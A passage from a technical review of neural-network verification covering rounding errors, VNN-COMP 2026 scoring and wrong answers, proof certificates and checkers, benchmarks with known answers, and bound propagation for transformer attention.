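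The risk from rounding depends on where a network comes from. Judging by these three, it is small at ordinary values of ε for someone who trained a 32-bit classifier themselves, but it is much larger for someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network.

### How the 2026 competition judges borderline cases

VNN-COMP checks a counterexample by running the network, so the result also depends on rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the small network that computes y = |x| never outputs more than 1 for x in [−1, 1], but with a tolerance on the input, x = 1.00005 could count as a counterexample to that property. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

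Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must meet its conditions exactly. The organisers run it through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU and ignore any output the tool reports. What happens next depends on the output:

- If it violates the property exactly, the tool earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty for a wrong answer.
- If it comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof keep theirs, as probably happened in the cruise-control benchmark.

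The tolerance on outputs protects tools when ONNX Runtime computes slightly different outputs for their valid counterexamples. But it also means that, for the small network, a tool could submit x = 1, where y is exactly 1, and earn full points for claiming to refute a true property.

Ladner and colleagues admit that the rule cannot settle the underlying problem. The reference run is itself rounded, so a counterexample very near the boundary can be classified differently depending on how the network is executed. Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but validity still depends on the implementation. The rule could even penalise a correct proof about real numbers if ONNX Runtime's rounding happens to break the property. That verdict would be right for someone who deploys the network with ONNX Runtime, but it concerns a different function from the one most tools analyse.

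The rule also doesn't test proofs directly, so a proof that fails under rounding keeps its points unless some tool finds an input that exposes the failure.

### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary. The output of the network that steers the car in the crosswind must differ from the ideal command by less than 1.25. If rounding can change that output by at most 0.001, proving a limit of 1.249 for the exact network is enough. But the 0.001 is hard to justify. A fixed guess fails for networks like Murray's altered ones, whose errors are a million times larger than normal.

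Murray's solution is to compute the allowance from the weights. Write m̂ for the lead that the 32-bit program computes. Let E₀ be a limit on the difference between m̂ and m at the input x, and E₁ a limit that holds for every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁, by the definition of E₁.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε, by the Lipschitz constant.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₀, by the definition of E₀.

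Together these show that m̂(x′) is positive whenever

m̂(x) > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

The argument has to use the exact network because the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

The method finds E₀ and E₁ by tracking the error from layer to layer. If D is the largest possible error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β. Here α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β is the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The method also checks that no value can exceed the largest number in the format. The limit on a sum's error holds for any order in which the hardware adds the terms.

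ERAN, an older verifier, instead adds an allowance for rounding to each product as it computes its bounds. Murray compared the two on the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. The ERAN columns refer to GPUPoly, its version for graphics processors.

| Classifier | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit as supplied |
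|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

The "measurements" come from also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. Rounding errors in that run are so small that its result can stand in for the exact one, with a proved allowance for the remaining error. The measured errors and activation sizes then replace some worst-case estimates.

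ERAN's supplied 32-bit mode runs its analysis in 32 bits, which makes the results looser still. Murray therefore also ran ERAN's 64-bit analysis with an allowance that understates the network's 32-bit rounding, which favours ERAN. It still certified only 17.49 per cent on Fashion MNIST and 3.00 per cent on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not entirely even, since all five networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, but ERAN had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image.

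The allowance for rounding error causes a larger loss on CIFAR-10 than on the 62-class character classifier, which has the same architecture and loses less than a percentage point. CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms relative to ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input while Lε does not.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and approved nothing for the altered networks at the usual ε. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python without a formal proof. The theory assumes that the hardware performs each operation separately with standard rounding. It does not cover fused operations or special routines that compute something other than a plain sum of products.

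### Using integers

Jia and Rinard suggested avoiding floating-point numbers. A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, usually of 8 bits, together with scale factors. Integer addition is exact and gives the same answer in any order, provided the total does not overflow. A neuron with 3,072 inputs adds products no larger than 128 × 128 = 16,384 in size, so the total stays below 51 million, while a 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion. Rounding occurs only when the program scales the total back to 8 bits for the next layer, and engineers can specify that step exactly.

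Quantising a network changes the function it computes, so a proof about the original does not carry over. People also can't simply pass the integer version to the usual tools. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou and α,β-CROWN represent real values, and that integers need fundamentally different representations. Existing methods for quantised networks use integer programming or solvers that reason about individual bits. For some networks whose weights have only two possible values, verification becomes a problem in pure true-or-false logic, for which fast solvers exist.

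Another approach is to keep the proof about the original network and bound how far the quantised version can differ from it. Murray notes that the methods for this assume both networks run in real arithmetic. They account for the change in the weights but not for the difference between real arithmetic and the arithmetic the program uses.

### Verifying the code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC analyse C code, including the exact rounding of each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew most of the correct answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. They gave each tool 900 seconds of processor time per program.

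| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

All the wrong answers from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms. PeSCo reported 10 faulty programs as safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. Many of the false alarms involved mathematical functions whose code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from an open-source library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on these programs disappeared, with almost no loss of correct answers.

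Size is the greater obstacle. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs made from VNN-COMP's reinforcement-learning benchmark, and the other tools solved none. The networks in these programs have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs in another group, and 10 of those 16 had layers only four neurons wide. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC raised its total to 231 correct answers but introduced 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

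Converting the VNN-COMP networks to C also showed that the implementation gap can make a safe program appear unsafe, as well as the reverse. For two of 208 properties that verifiers had refuted, none of the known counterexamples worked on the C program.

### Fixing the order of operations

A proof about code requires the code to compute one definite function, so the order of operations must be fixed. This is straightforward for small devices. Manino and colleagues used onnx2c, which converts an ONNX file into plain C with every operation written out. On larger machines, fixing the order means giving up some of the parallel execution and automatic choice of algorithm that make networks fast. A proof about one implementation also does not apply to another. Fixing the order guarantees only that the program always gives the same answer for a given input, and that answer may be wrong.

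Murray's allowance seems the better choice for 32-bit networks made of ordinary sums, because it covers every order of addition with little loss on four of the five classifiers. It does not yet help with the shorter formats often used on fast hardware. In 16-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error of one operation can reach 1/2,048. The method works only if this figure, multiplied by the number of terms in a sum, is far below 1, and for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs the product is 1.5. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN certified any 16-bit network on any image. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which keeps the errors much smaller. Murray proposes modelling this kind of hardware next.

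## How can a verifier's own answer be checked?

Verifiers can have ordinary programming bugs as well as rounding errors. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of intricate code, and one bug can make either tool report that a false property has been proved.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no such test is available when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) that verifiers currently give no evidence for this second answer, although it is the one a safety argument relies on.

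### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count the answers in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, gave no such answers.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Credited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
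| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The counts do not separate false proofs from bad counterexamples. Agate was unfinished, and a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples made them invalid. All 254 of its credited answers are proofs, so the 955 is probably a poor measure of the quality of Agate's proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, has since fixed the bug.

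When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that claims a violation to prove it. A tool that claims a proof earns its points without any evidence if nobody contradicts it.

Under this rule, 204 unproved claims from SobolBox earned credit as proofs. The tool samples inputs, searches around the ones with the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found leave no room for a violation. An input it never tried could still break the property, and the tool's own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". With 10 points for a credited answer and a 150-point penalty for a contradicted one, unproved claims gain points on average as long as more than 15 in 16 go uncontradicted.

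### Networks whose answers are known in advance

The rule is weakest on hard problems where no tool can find a counterexample. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no participant refuted any of its properties. The Marabou team reported proofs for all of them, but these later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

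Their response was to build networks with hidden counterexamples:

1. Take an input x₀ and a permitted distance ε. Choose a random point within that distance, and a wrong class for it.
2. Train the network to give that point the wrong class, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easy to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks elsewhere around x₀.
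4. Run the finished network on the planted point to confirm that it gets the wrong class. Then try a stronger attack, and discard the instance if the attack finds a counterexample.

The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The known answers come from running the networks, so they do not depend on any verifier. About half the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The version in the 2025 competition dropped this protection. Kaulen and colleagues state that all of its instances have counterexamples, so a developer who reads this knows never to claim a proof on that version.

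SoundnessBench cannot test whether a verifier recognises true properties. To test this, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriStress-GT, a set of methods for building networks that are robust by construction. One method uses pairs of neurons that take the same input s and compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c). Because b is larger than c, the first output minus the second is never negative. The correct class's score is a small positive constant plus the average of these differences, and every other class scores 0, so the correct class always has the highest score.

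A person can see this from the formula, but a verifier may fail to prove it. Suppose s lies in [−1, 1], b is 0.1, c is −0.1 and the constant is 0.05. The correct class scores at least 0.05, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.85 because it allows the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 0.9. Since s can be the output of a network of any size, the designers can make the problem harder without changing the answer.

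Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances, with 600 seconds for each.

| Tool | Proved | False counterexample claims | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They trace many of the false claims to numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 0.999 times the distance to the nearest real counterexample. Every property in the 225 instances is true, so these instances cannot reveal a false proof. In a separate test with ε slightly larger than the distance to the nearest counterexample, one unnamed verifier reported false properties as proved.

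A classifier is not robust if any other class can overtake the correct one. The bug was in an optional step of the verifier, which checked the other classes in turn but returned only the result for the last. If an earlier class could overtake the correct one but the last could not, the verifier reported that no counterexample existed. Its developers have fixed the bug.

Some labels in VeriStress-GT depend more on software than others, although the paper describes them as analytic proofs. For 31 instances, an integer-programming solver computed the distance to the nearest counterexample. For another 22, the designers searched for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and accepted the instance as robust if they found none. The remaining 172 have proofs that a person can read.

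The competition has not yet changed its scoring to use known answers, although its main track includes SoundnessBench and a set of logical formulas encoded as networks. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using such answers as the ground truth. ACT has a less demanding safeguard, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds ACT has computed. Tests like these can expose a faulty verifier, but a verifier that passes them all may still be wrong about other networks.

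### A proof as a list of multipliers

A proof certificate makes it possible to check a single answer without trusting the program that produced it. Suppose a verifier claims that no numbers satisfy x ≤ 1, y ≤ x and y ≥ 2 together. Written with zero on the right, the conditions are

x − 1 ≤ 0

y − x ≤ 0

2 − y ≤ 0.

If all three conditions held, their sum would hold too. But x and y cancel in the sum and leave 1 ≤ 0, so no x and y satisfy all three. Some problems need multipliers. For example, if the last condition were 2y ≥ 3 (that is, 3 − 2y ≤ 0), doubling the other two before adding would give the contradiction.

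Farkas' lemma guarantees that any finite set of linear inequalities with no solution has nonnegative multipliers for which the weighted sum is a contradiction of this kind. The multipliers (1, 1 and 1 in the first example, 2, 2 and 1 in the second) are the certificate. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a sophisticated solver.

For a ReLU network, each case of a split needs its own multipliers. Take again the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the property that y never exceeds 1.5. A counterexample would need 1.5 − y ≤ 0, and splitting at x = 0 gives two cases:

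- If x ≥ 0, the network computes y = x. Adding x − 1 ≤ 0, y − x ≤ 0 and 1.5 − y ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0.
- If x ≤ 0, the network computes y = −x. Adding −1 − x ≤ 0, y + x ≤ 0 and 1.5 − y ≤ 0 again gives 0.5 ≤ 0.

The complete proof is a tree with the split at its root and a list of multipliers at each of its two leaves. The checker does the addition at every leaf and confirms that the cases at each split cover all possibilities. If the second case were missing, the proof would be invalid even though the arithmetic in the first is correct.

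In larger networks, the tree branches each time the verifier fixes a neuron's sign. Verifiers also use the ReLU operation to tighten bounds. For instance, if a neuron's input is never above 0, neither is its output. The certificate records this step as a separate lemma because it is not a sum of inequalities, and includes multipliers that justify the bound it starts from.

### Checking Marabou's proofs

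*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Omri Isac and colleagues, added certificates of this kind to Marabou. On ACAS Xu, producing them slowed verification by 5.7 per cent on average. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding causes Marabou to produce a false proof, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

The proofs can be extremely long because a tree can have exponentially many leaves, whereas a counterexample is just one input. Isac and colleagues explain that a method that always produced short proofs would establish that NP = coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, and that such a method may not exist. Even so, proofs can contain a lot of unnecessary material. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports cutting their size by 37 to 82 per cent and the time to check them by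 30 to 88 per cent, though the verifier takes somewhat longer to run.

The checker could also have bugs. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote a replacement in the theorem prover Imandra. They also used Imandra to prove that the new checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, which is more reliable but scales less well.

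A verified checker would also help with proofs about whole systems. Desmartin and colleagues expect it to make neural network verifiers easier to adopt in interactive theorem provers, many of which already incorporate general-purpose solvers in a similar way. In the proofs about the car in the crosswind and the antibiotic device, a checked certificate could replace the assumption that Marabou's answer is correct. However, the certificate applies to the table of equations into which Marabou has translated the network, so a mistake in that translation could still go unnoticed.

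### Shorter proofs and larger checkers

The format proposed in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* leaves out the multipliers and records only the tree. For an example network with four hidden neurons, the recorded cases are:

- neuron 4 inactive
- neuron 4 active, neuron 2 inactive
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 active
- neurons 4 and 2 active, neuron 1 inactive.

The checker has about 800 lines of code. It reads the weights directly from the ONNX file and uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to confirm that no counterexample exists in each case. The format can be used with different tools, because most leading verifiers split problems on neurons. Duong and colleagues adapted two verifiers to produce it and tested the checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which have several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. They report that the checker significantly outperformed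 the earlier approach to checking proofs.

The drawback is that people have to trust much more than 800 lines. The case "neuron 4 inactive" leaves three neurons undecided and so covers eight combinations of signs, so Gurobi may have to repeat part of the search. Gurobi also calculates in floating-point numbers, and an external solver led to Marabou's false proofs in 2023. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard.

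Another option is to prove the verifier correct, so that its answers need no certificate. Tobler and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz certifier, but their proof, like a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic, does not cover rounding in the network. Proving and running everything in one system is also slow, as TorchLean's results on digit classifiers show.

### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

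Vibecheck came second in 2026, only 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI what they want instead of writing the code themselves. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

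Wehbe and Bak's description of Vibecheck for the competition does not explain how they tested it. The competition is a substantial test, though, and Vibecheck earned credit for more than 3,000 answers without a recorded error. The organisers checked the counterexamples by running the networks. The evidence for the proofs is that no other tool produced a valid counterexample, which was also true of SobolBox's 204 credited guesses. Vibecheck's record is much stronger, since α,β-CROWN proved a similar number of properties and the two programs probably agree on most of them. But they also share techniques, so they may make the same mistakes.

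Certificates matter more for code produced in this way. The developers of a conventional verifier at least thought about each part as they wrote it, whereas two people directing an AI tool may never read most of the result. Passing the tests is also less reassuring than it looks, because an AI tool that keeps revising a program until it passes removes only the errors that the tests reveal. The bug with "or" conditions could easily survive this process, because it appeared only with a particular option switched on and a particular order of classes.

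If a verifier produces certificates, people don't have to read its code or trust whoever or whatever wrote it. They can concentrate on the checker, which is far smaller. An AI tool could then try aggressive optimisations to the verifier at little risk, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

### Should certificates be compulsory?

Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Producing proofs adds only 5.7 per cent overhead in Marabou, but that figure comes from networks with 300 neurons and a verifier built around linear programming. The fastest tools, which handle many cases at once on a graphics processor, would have to save enough information about each case for a checker to reconstruct the argument.

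Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already compute most of the information a checker would need. Troxell and colleagues classify the bounds behind α,β-CROWN as dual certificates, so its slopes and multipliers serve the same purpose as the multipliers in Farkas' lemma. A checker could use them to recompute each bound without searching for good values again. But a proof with 100,000 cases and 10,000 unstable neurons would need a billion slopes, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Storing only the tree of cases takes much less space, but the checker then has to solve every case again.

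Rounding would add to the computation, because a verifier that stops as soon as its 32-bit bound is barely good enough may produce a proof that fails in exact arithmetic. It would have to keep going until the bound had some margin. Existing checkers also support only some types of network. The one by Duong and colleagues supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so a strict rule today would exclude the vision transformers and the power-grid networks with their sines and cosines.

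For now, the competition could score certified proofs separately and give the checker a generous time limit. This would reward tools that produce certificates without excluding the others. The case for requiring certificates is stronger outside the competition, because a manufacturer verifies a network once and may then use it for years. α,β-CROWN needs about two seconds for many of the ACAS Xu proofs. Even if checking took a hundred times as long, all 139 true properties could be checked in less than eight hours at that rate.

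## Can bound-based verification handle transformers and image generators?

Bound propagation works well on networks that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU. Transformers also contain attention, which multiplies varying quantities by each other and makes the bounds loose. This is why Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention-based network in their braking problem before attempting any proofs.

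### What attention computes

A transformer represents each word of a sentence, or each patch of an image, as a vector. To update one word, an attention head takes three steps:

1. It computes a vector called the query from that word, and two more vectors, a key and a value, from every word.
2. It gives each word j a score s_j, the dot product of the query with that word's key (usually divided by a constant).
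3. It turns the scores into weights and outputs the average of the values with those weights.

The function that turns scores into weights is softmax. With K words, the weight of word j is

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a word with a high score gets most of the total. Each layer runs several heads side by side and then applies an ordinary network to every word separately.

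Attention is hard to verify for two reasons. First, the dot product in step 2 and the average in step 3 both multiply two quantities that depend on the input. In an ordinary layer one factor is a fixed weight, so a linear formula can represent the product exactly, but no linear formula equals the product of two unknowns. Second, softmax makes each attention weight depend on every score.

### Bounding a product

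Suppose q and k can each be anything from −1 to 1. Neither 1 + q nor 1 − k is ever negative, so their product isn't either, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ 1 + q − k.

The same argument with q and k exchanged gives qk ≤ 1 − q + k. Both bounds are linear, and each is tight in one part of the range and loose in another. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the second bound gives −1, and the first gives 3.

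Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to transformers in 2020 with a method that always uses the first kind of bound. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which describes the possible values as a zonotope, meaning a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two linear bounds. The smaller of the two would be better than either, but it is not a linear formula, and keeping both for every product leads to exponentially many combinations. Their way out is to write the smaller of two quantities A and B as

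min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

They can replace the ReLU by a line with slope α, as verifiers do for ordinary neurons, and the bound becomes (1 − α)A + αB. Setting α = 0 gives the method of Shi and colleagues. In the example, α = 1/2 makes q and k cancel and leaves qk ≤ 1, the true maximum, while either bound alone would allow 3.

The tool, BuFFeT, comes in two versions. One chooses 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule, and the other searches for the best slopes with gradient methods, much as α,β-CROWN does for real ReLU neurons. Liu and colleagues tested both on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they let the vector of a single word vary and looked for the largest distance at which the tool could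 prove that the classification stays the same.

The new bounds made little difference with one layer. With six, the searched slopes proved robustness at up to 3.6 times the distance the older method reached, and the simple rule at up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the best improvement was about 2.7 times. These figures are best cases, but the searched slopes did worse than the older method in only one task. The gain grows with depth because looseness in each layer's bounds carries into the next, which also means the older bounds were deteriorating quickly after only a few layers.

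### Bounding softmax exactly

Suppose three words have scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, each between −1 and 1, and values 2, 1 and 0. How large can the weighted average of the values be?

A simple method bounds each weight separately. A weight is largest when its own score is 1 and the other two are −1, which gives e/(e + 2e⁻¹) = 0.787. Using that limit for the first two words gives an upper bound of 2 × 0.787 + 1 × 0.787 = 2.36, although no weighted average of 2, 1 and 0 can exceed 2. The bound is too high because the calculation gives two words 78.7 per cent of the weight each, which adds up to more than 100 per cent.

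The exact maximum is easy to find because it always occurs at a corner of the box of scores, where every score is at one of its limits. Suppose s₂ and s₃ are fixed. The output is a mixture of the first value, 2, and the average of the other two words, and raising s₁ shifts the mixture towards 2 without changing that average. The output is therefore largest with s₁ at its upper limit if 2 is above the average, and at its lower limit if 2 is below it. The same argument applies to every score.

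Three scores have 8 corners, but 128 scores have about 3 × 10³⁸. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that, for K scores, only K + 1 corners need checking. To reach the highest possible average, ρ, every word whose value is above ρ should have its highest score, and every word whose value is below ρ should have its lowest. ρ isn't known in advance, but once the words are sorted by value, there are only K + 1 places to split the list between the two groups.

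| Scores at their upper limit | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| the first | 1.68 |
| the first and second | 1.40 |
| all three | 1.00 |

The exact maximum is 1.68. No sound method that uses only the interval for each score can give a smaller limit, because some scores within those intervals reach 1.68. If we also knew that the first two scores always rose and fell together, we could rule out the corner where one is high and the other low, and the true maximum would be 1.40.

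Earlier methods bounded softmax first and then multiplied by the values, so they could not use the fact that the values determine which corner matters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added their exact solution to a CROWN-family verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with attention.

| Classifier | ε | Proved robust, standard CROWN | Proved robust, with exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
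| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing, full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full transformer block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The percentages for digits are of the images that the network classifies correctly, and those in the last two rows are of all images. A full block also contains the ordinary network that follows attention. For these rows, the second method takes the better of its own bound and CROWN's for each rival class, so it never does worse than CROWN.

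The results in the first two rows are impressive, but telling 0 from 1 is about the easiest task in image recognition. With ten digits, or with a full block, most images are still unproved. The exact solution removes one source of looseness, but others remain. The intervals for the scores are too wide, the method replaces each varying value by its limit, and it adds up worst cases for different words that may never occur together in a single image. In the full blocks, the loose treatment of the layers after attention also contributes.

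On some small attention blocks, the method took less than a tenth of a second per problem, while a branch-and-bound search took more than four minutes. In two of the settings, the method also proved more cases (62.5 against 50.0 per cent, and 50.0 against 29.2). On a block with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, α-CROWN did better with its adjustable slopes.

In an experiment with artificial attention problems, two verification methods proved fewer cases as the inputs grew longer. With four words, the exact method proved 18.0 per cent of the cases and an earlier softmax bound proved 12.8 per cent. With 16 words, the figures fell to 0.7 per cent and zero, and from 32 words on neither method proved any. At 128 words, which is shorter than a typical chatbot prompt, the strongest attacks still left the correct answer ahead by about 0.01 on average, but the exact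 method could only prove that it was not behind by more than 0.53.

### Softmax may not be the main obstacle

*Vertex-Softmax* attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, while *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) attributes it to the product of query and key. The two views can be reconciled. Standard bounds on softmax were loose, as the results on digits show, but once the score intervals are given, exact bounds take little more computation than sorting a list. The difficulty of the whole problem must therefore come from something other than softmax.

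Ataei proves that the difficulty in verifying attention comes from the product of queries and keys. If the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary, a computer can efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard, even with two words.

The paper also addresses how loose these bounds can be. When any of these methods fails to prove a head robust, either the head is fragile or the bound is loose, and none of the earlier transformer verifiers guarantees a limit on the looseness. Suppose that at some radius the output can move by 1 and a bound exceeds the true worst case by 1. If the radius shrinks to a tenth, the output can move by about 0.1. The excess of an ordinary interval bound also shrinks to about 0.1, so the bound is still as loose relative to the output's movement. The new certificate's excess shrinks with the square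 of the radius, to 0.01, so the certificate becomes nearly exact for small changes. Ataei proves that this rate is the best the method can achieve.

The certificate introduces a new unknown for every product of two unknowns and requires the new unknowns to be consistent with each other. If Y stands for x², for example, the certificate requires Y ≥ x², because a solver can handle that condition but not Y = x². This tracks where the head attends together with the values it retrieves. The exponential in softmax needs only a straight line as an upper bound, because the solver can represent the lower bound exactly.

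On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, the certificate was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei attributes the difference to bound propagation treating one operation at a time. Linear formulas let straight-line terms cancel, as in the absolute-value network at the start, but not curved ones. If one operation contributes x² and another −x², with x between −1 and 1, the best constant upper limits are 1 and 0. These limits add up to 1 although the terms themselves always add up to 0, and no choice of slopes removes this gap.

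GPT-2 is a real language model, which makes these the most realistic networks in this line of work. But each certificate covers only one head. It bounds what that head adds to the model's internal state when the vectors it reads are changed directly. A certificate for the model's output would have to combine 144 heads in 12 layers, along with the operations between them, and each layer would start from the bounds computed for the previous one.

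### How large are the transformers that verifiers can handle?

The competition's transformer benchmark consists of two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and divides a CIFAR-10 picture into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Their designers reduced the number of layers and heads because larger networks were too hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales each vector by its own spread, with a version that uses fixed constants after training. The networks classify about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. For each query, the tools have 100 seconds to determine whether a network's answer can change when every colour value moves by up to 1/255.

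Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the 200 instances in 2026.

| Tool | Claimed proofs |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT came tenth overall, and on the CIFAR-100 classifiers it proved 35 properties where α,β-CROWN proved 127. A perfect score on the hardest architecture is therefore surprising. It may be correct. The designers had removed every instance for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so perhaps all 200 properties are true. But the same filter means that a faulty verifier would probably go unpunished here, as the designers themselves warn. Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 were for this same benchmark. ACT did not take part in SoundnessBench, which might have settled the matter, and it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks. Until someone checks its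 proofs, 123 is the safer figure for what tools can do. (The scoring rule makes this more than a curiosity. ACT's 200 set the standard for a full score, which cost α,β-CROWN 38.5 of the 56 points it dropped in the entire main track.)

Even on networks this small, the best-tested tool leaves more than a third of the questions open. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, and today's language models are far larger still. Difficulty also depends on how much of the input may vary. BuFFeT can prove something about TinyBERT, which has about 14 million parameters, because only one word varies, and only slightly. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that bounds would still be useful at the last layer of a deep transformer if every word could vary.

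### What is a small change to a sentence?

A small change to a photograph shifts each colour value by a step or so, but words can't be changed in such small steps. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector, and the verifier checks the vectors within a short distance of that vector. Almost none of these nearby vectors correspond to words.

A small region contains no word except the original, so the proof covers only the original sentence and inputs that nobody can type. A region large enough to include a replacement word's vector may also include unwanted words. Models learn these vectors largely from the words that appear near each word, so "good" and "bad", which appear in similar sentences, can be close together. A film review with "bad" in place of "good" should get a different verdict, so a correct classifier would fail a specification that required the same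 verdict for both. BuFFeT's improvement by a factor of 3.6 is an advance in computing bounds, but it doesn't show which words, if any, the larger region contains.

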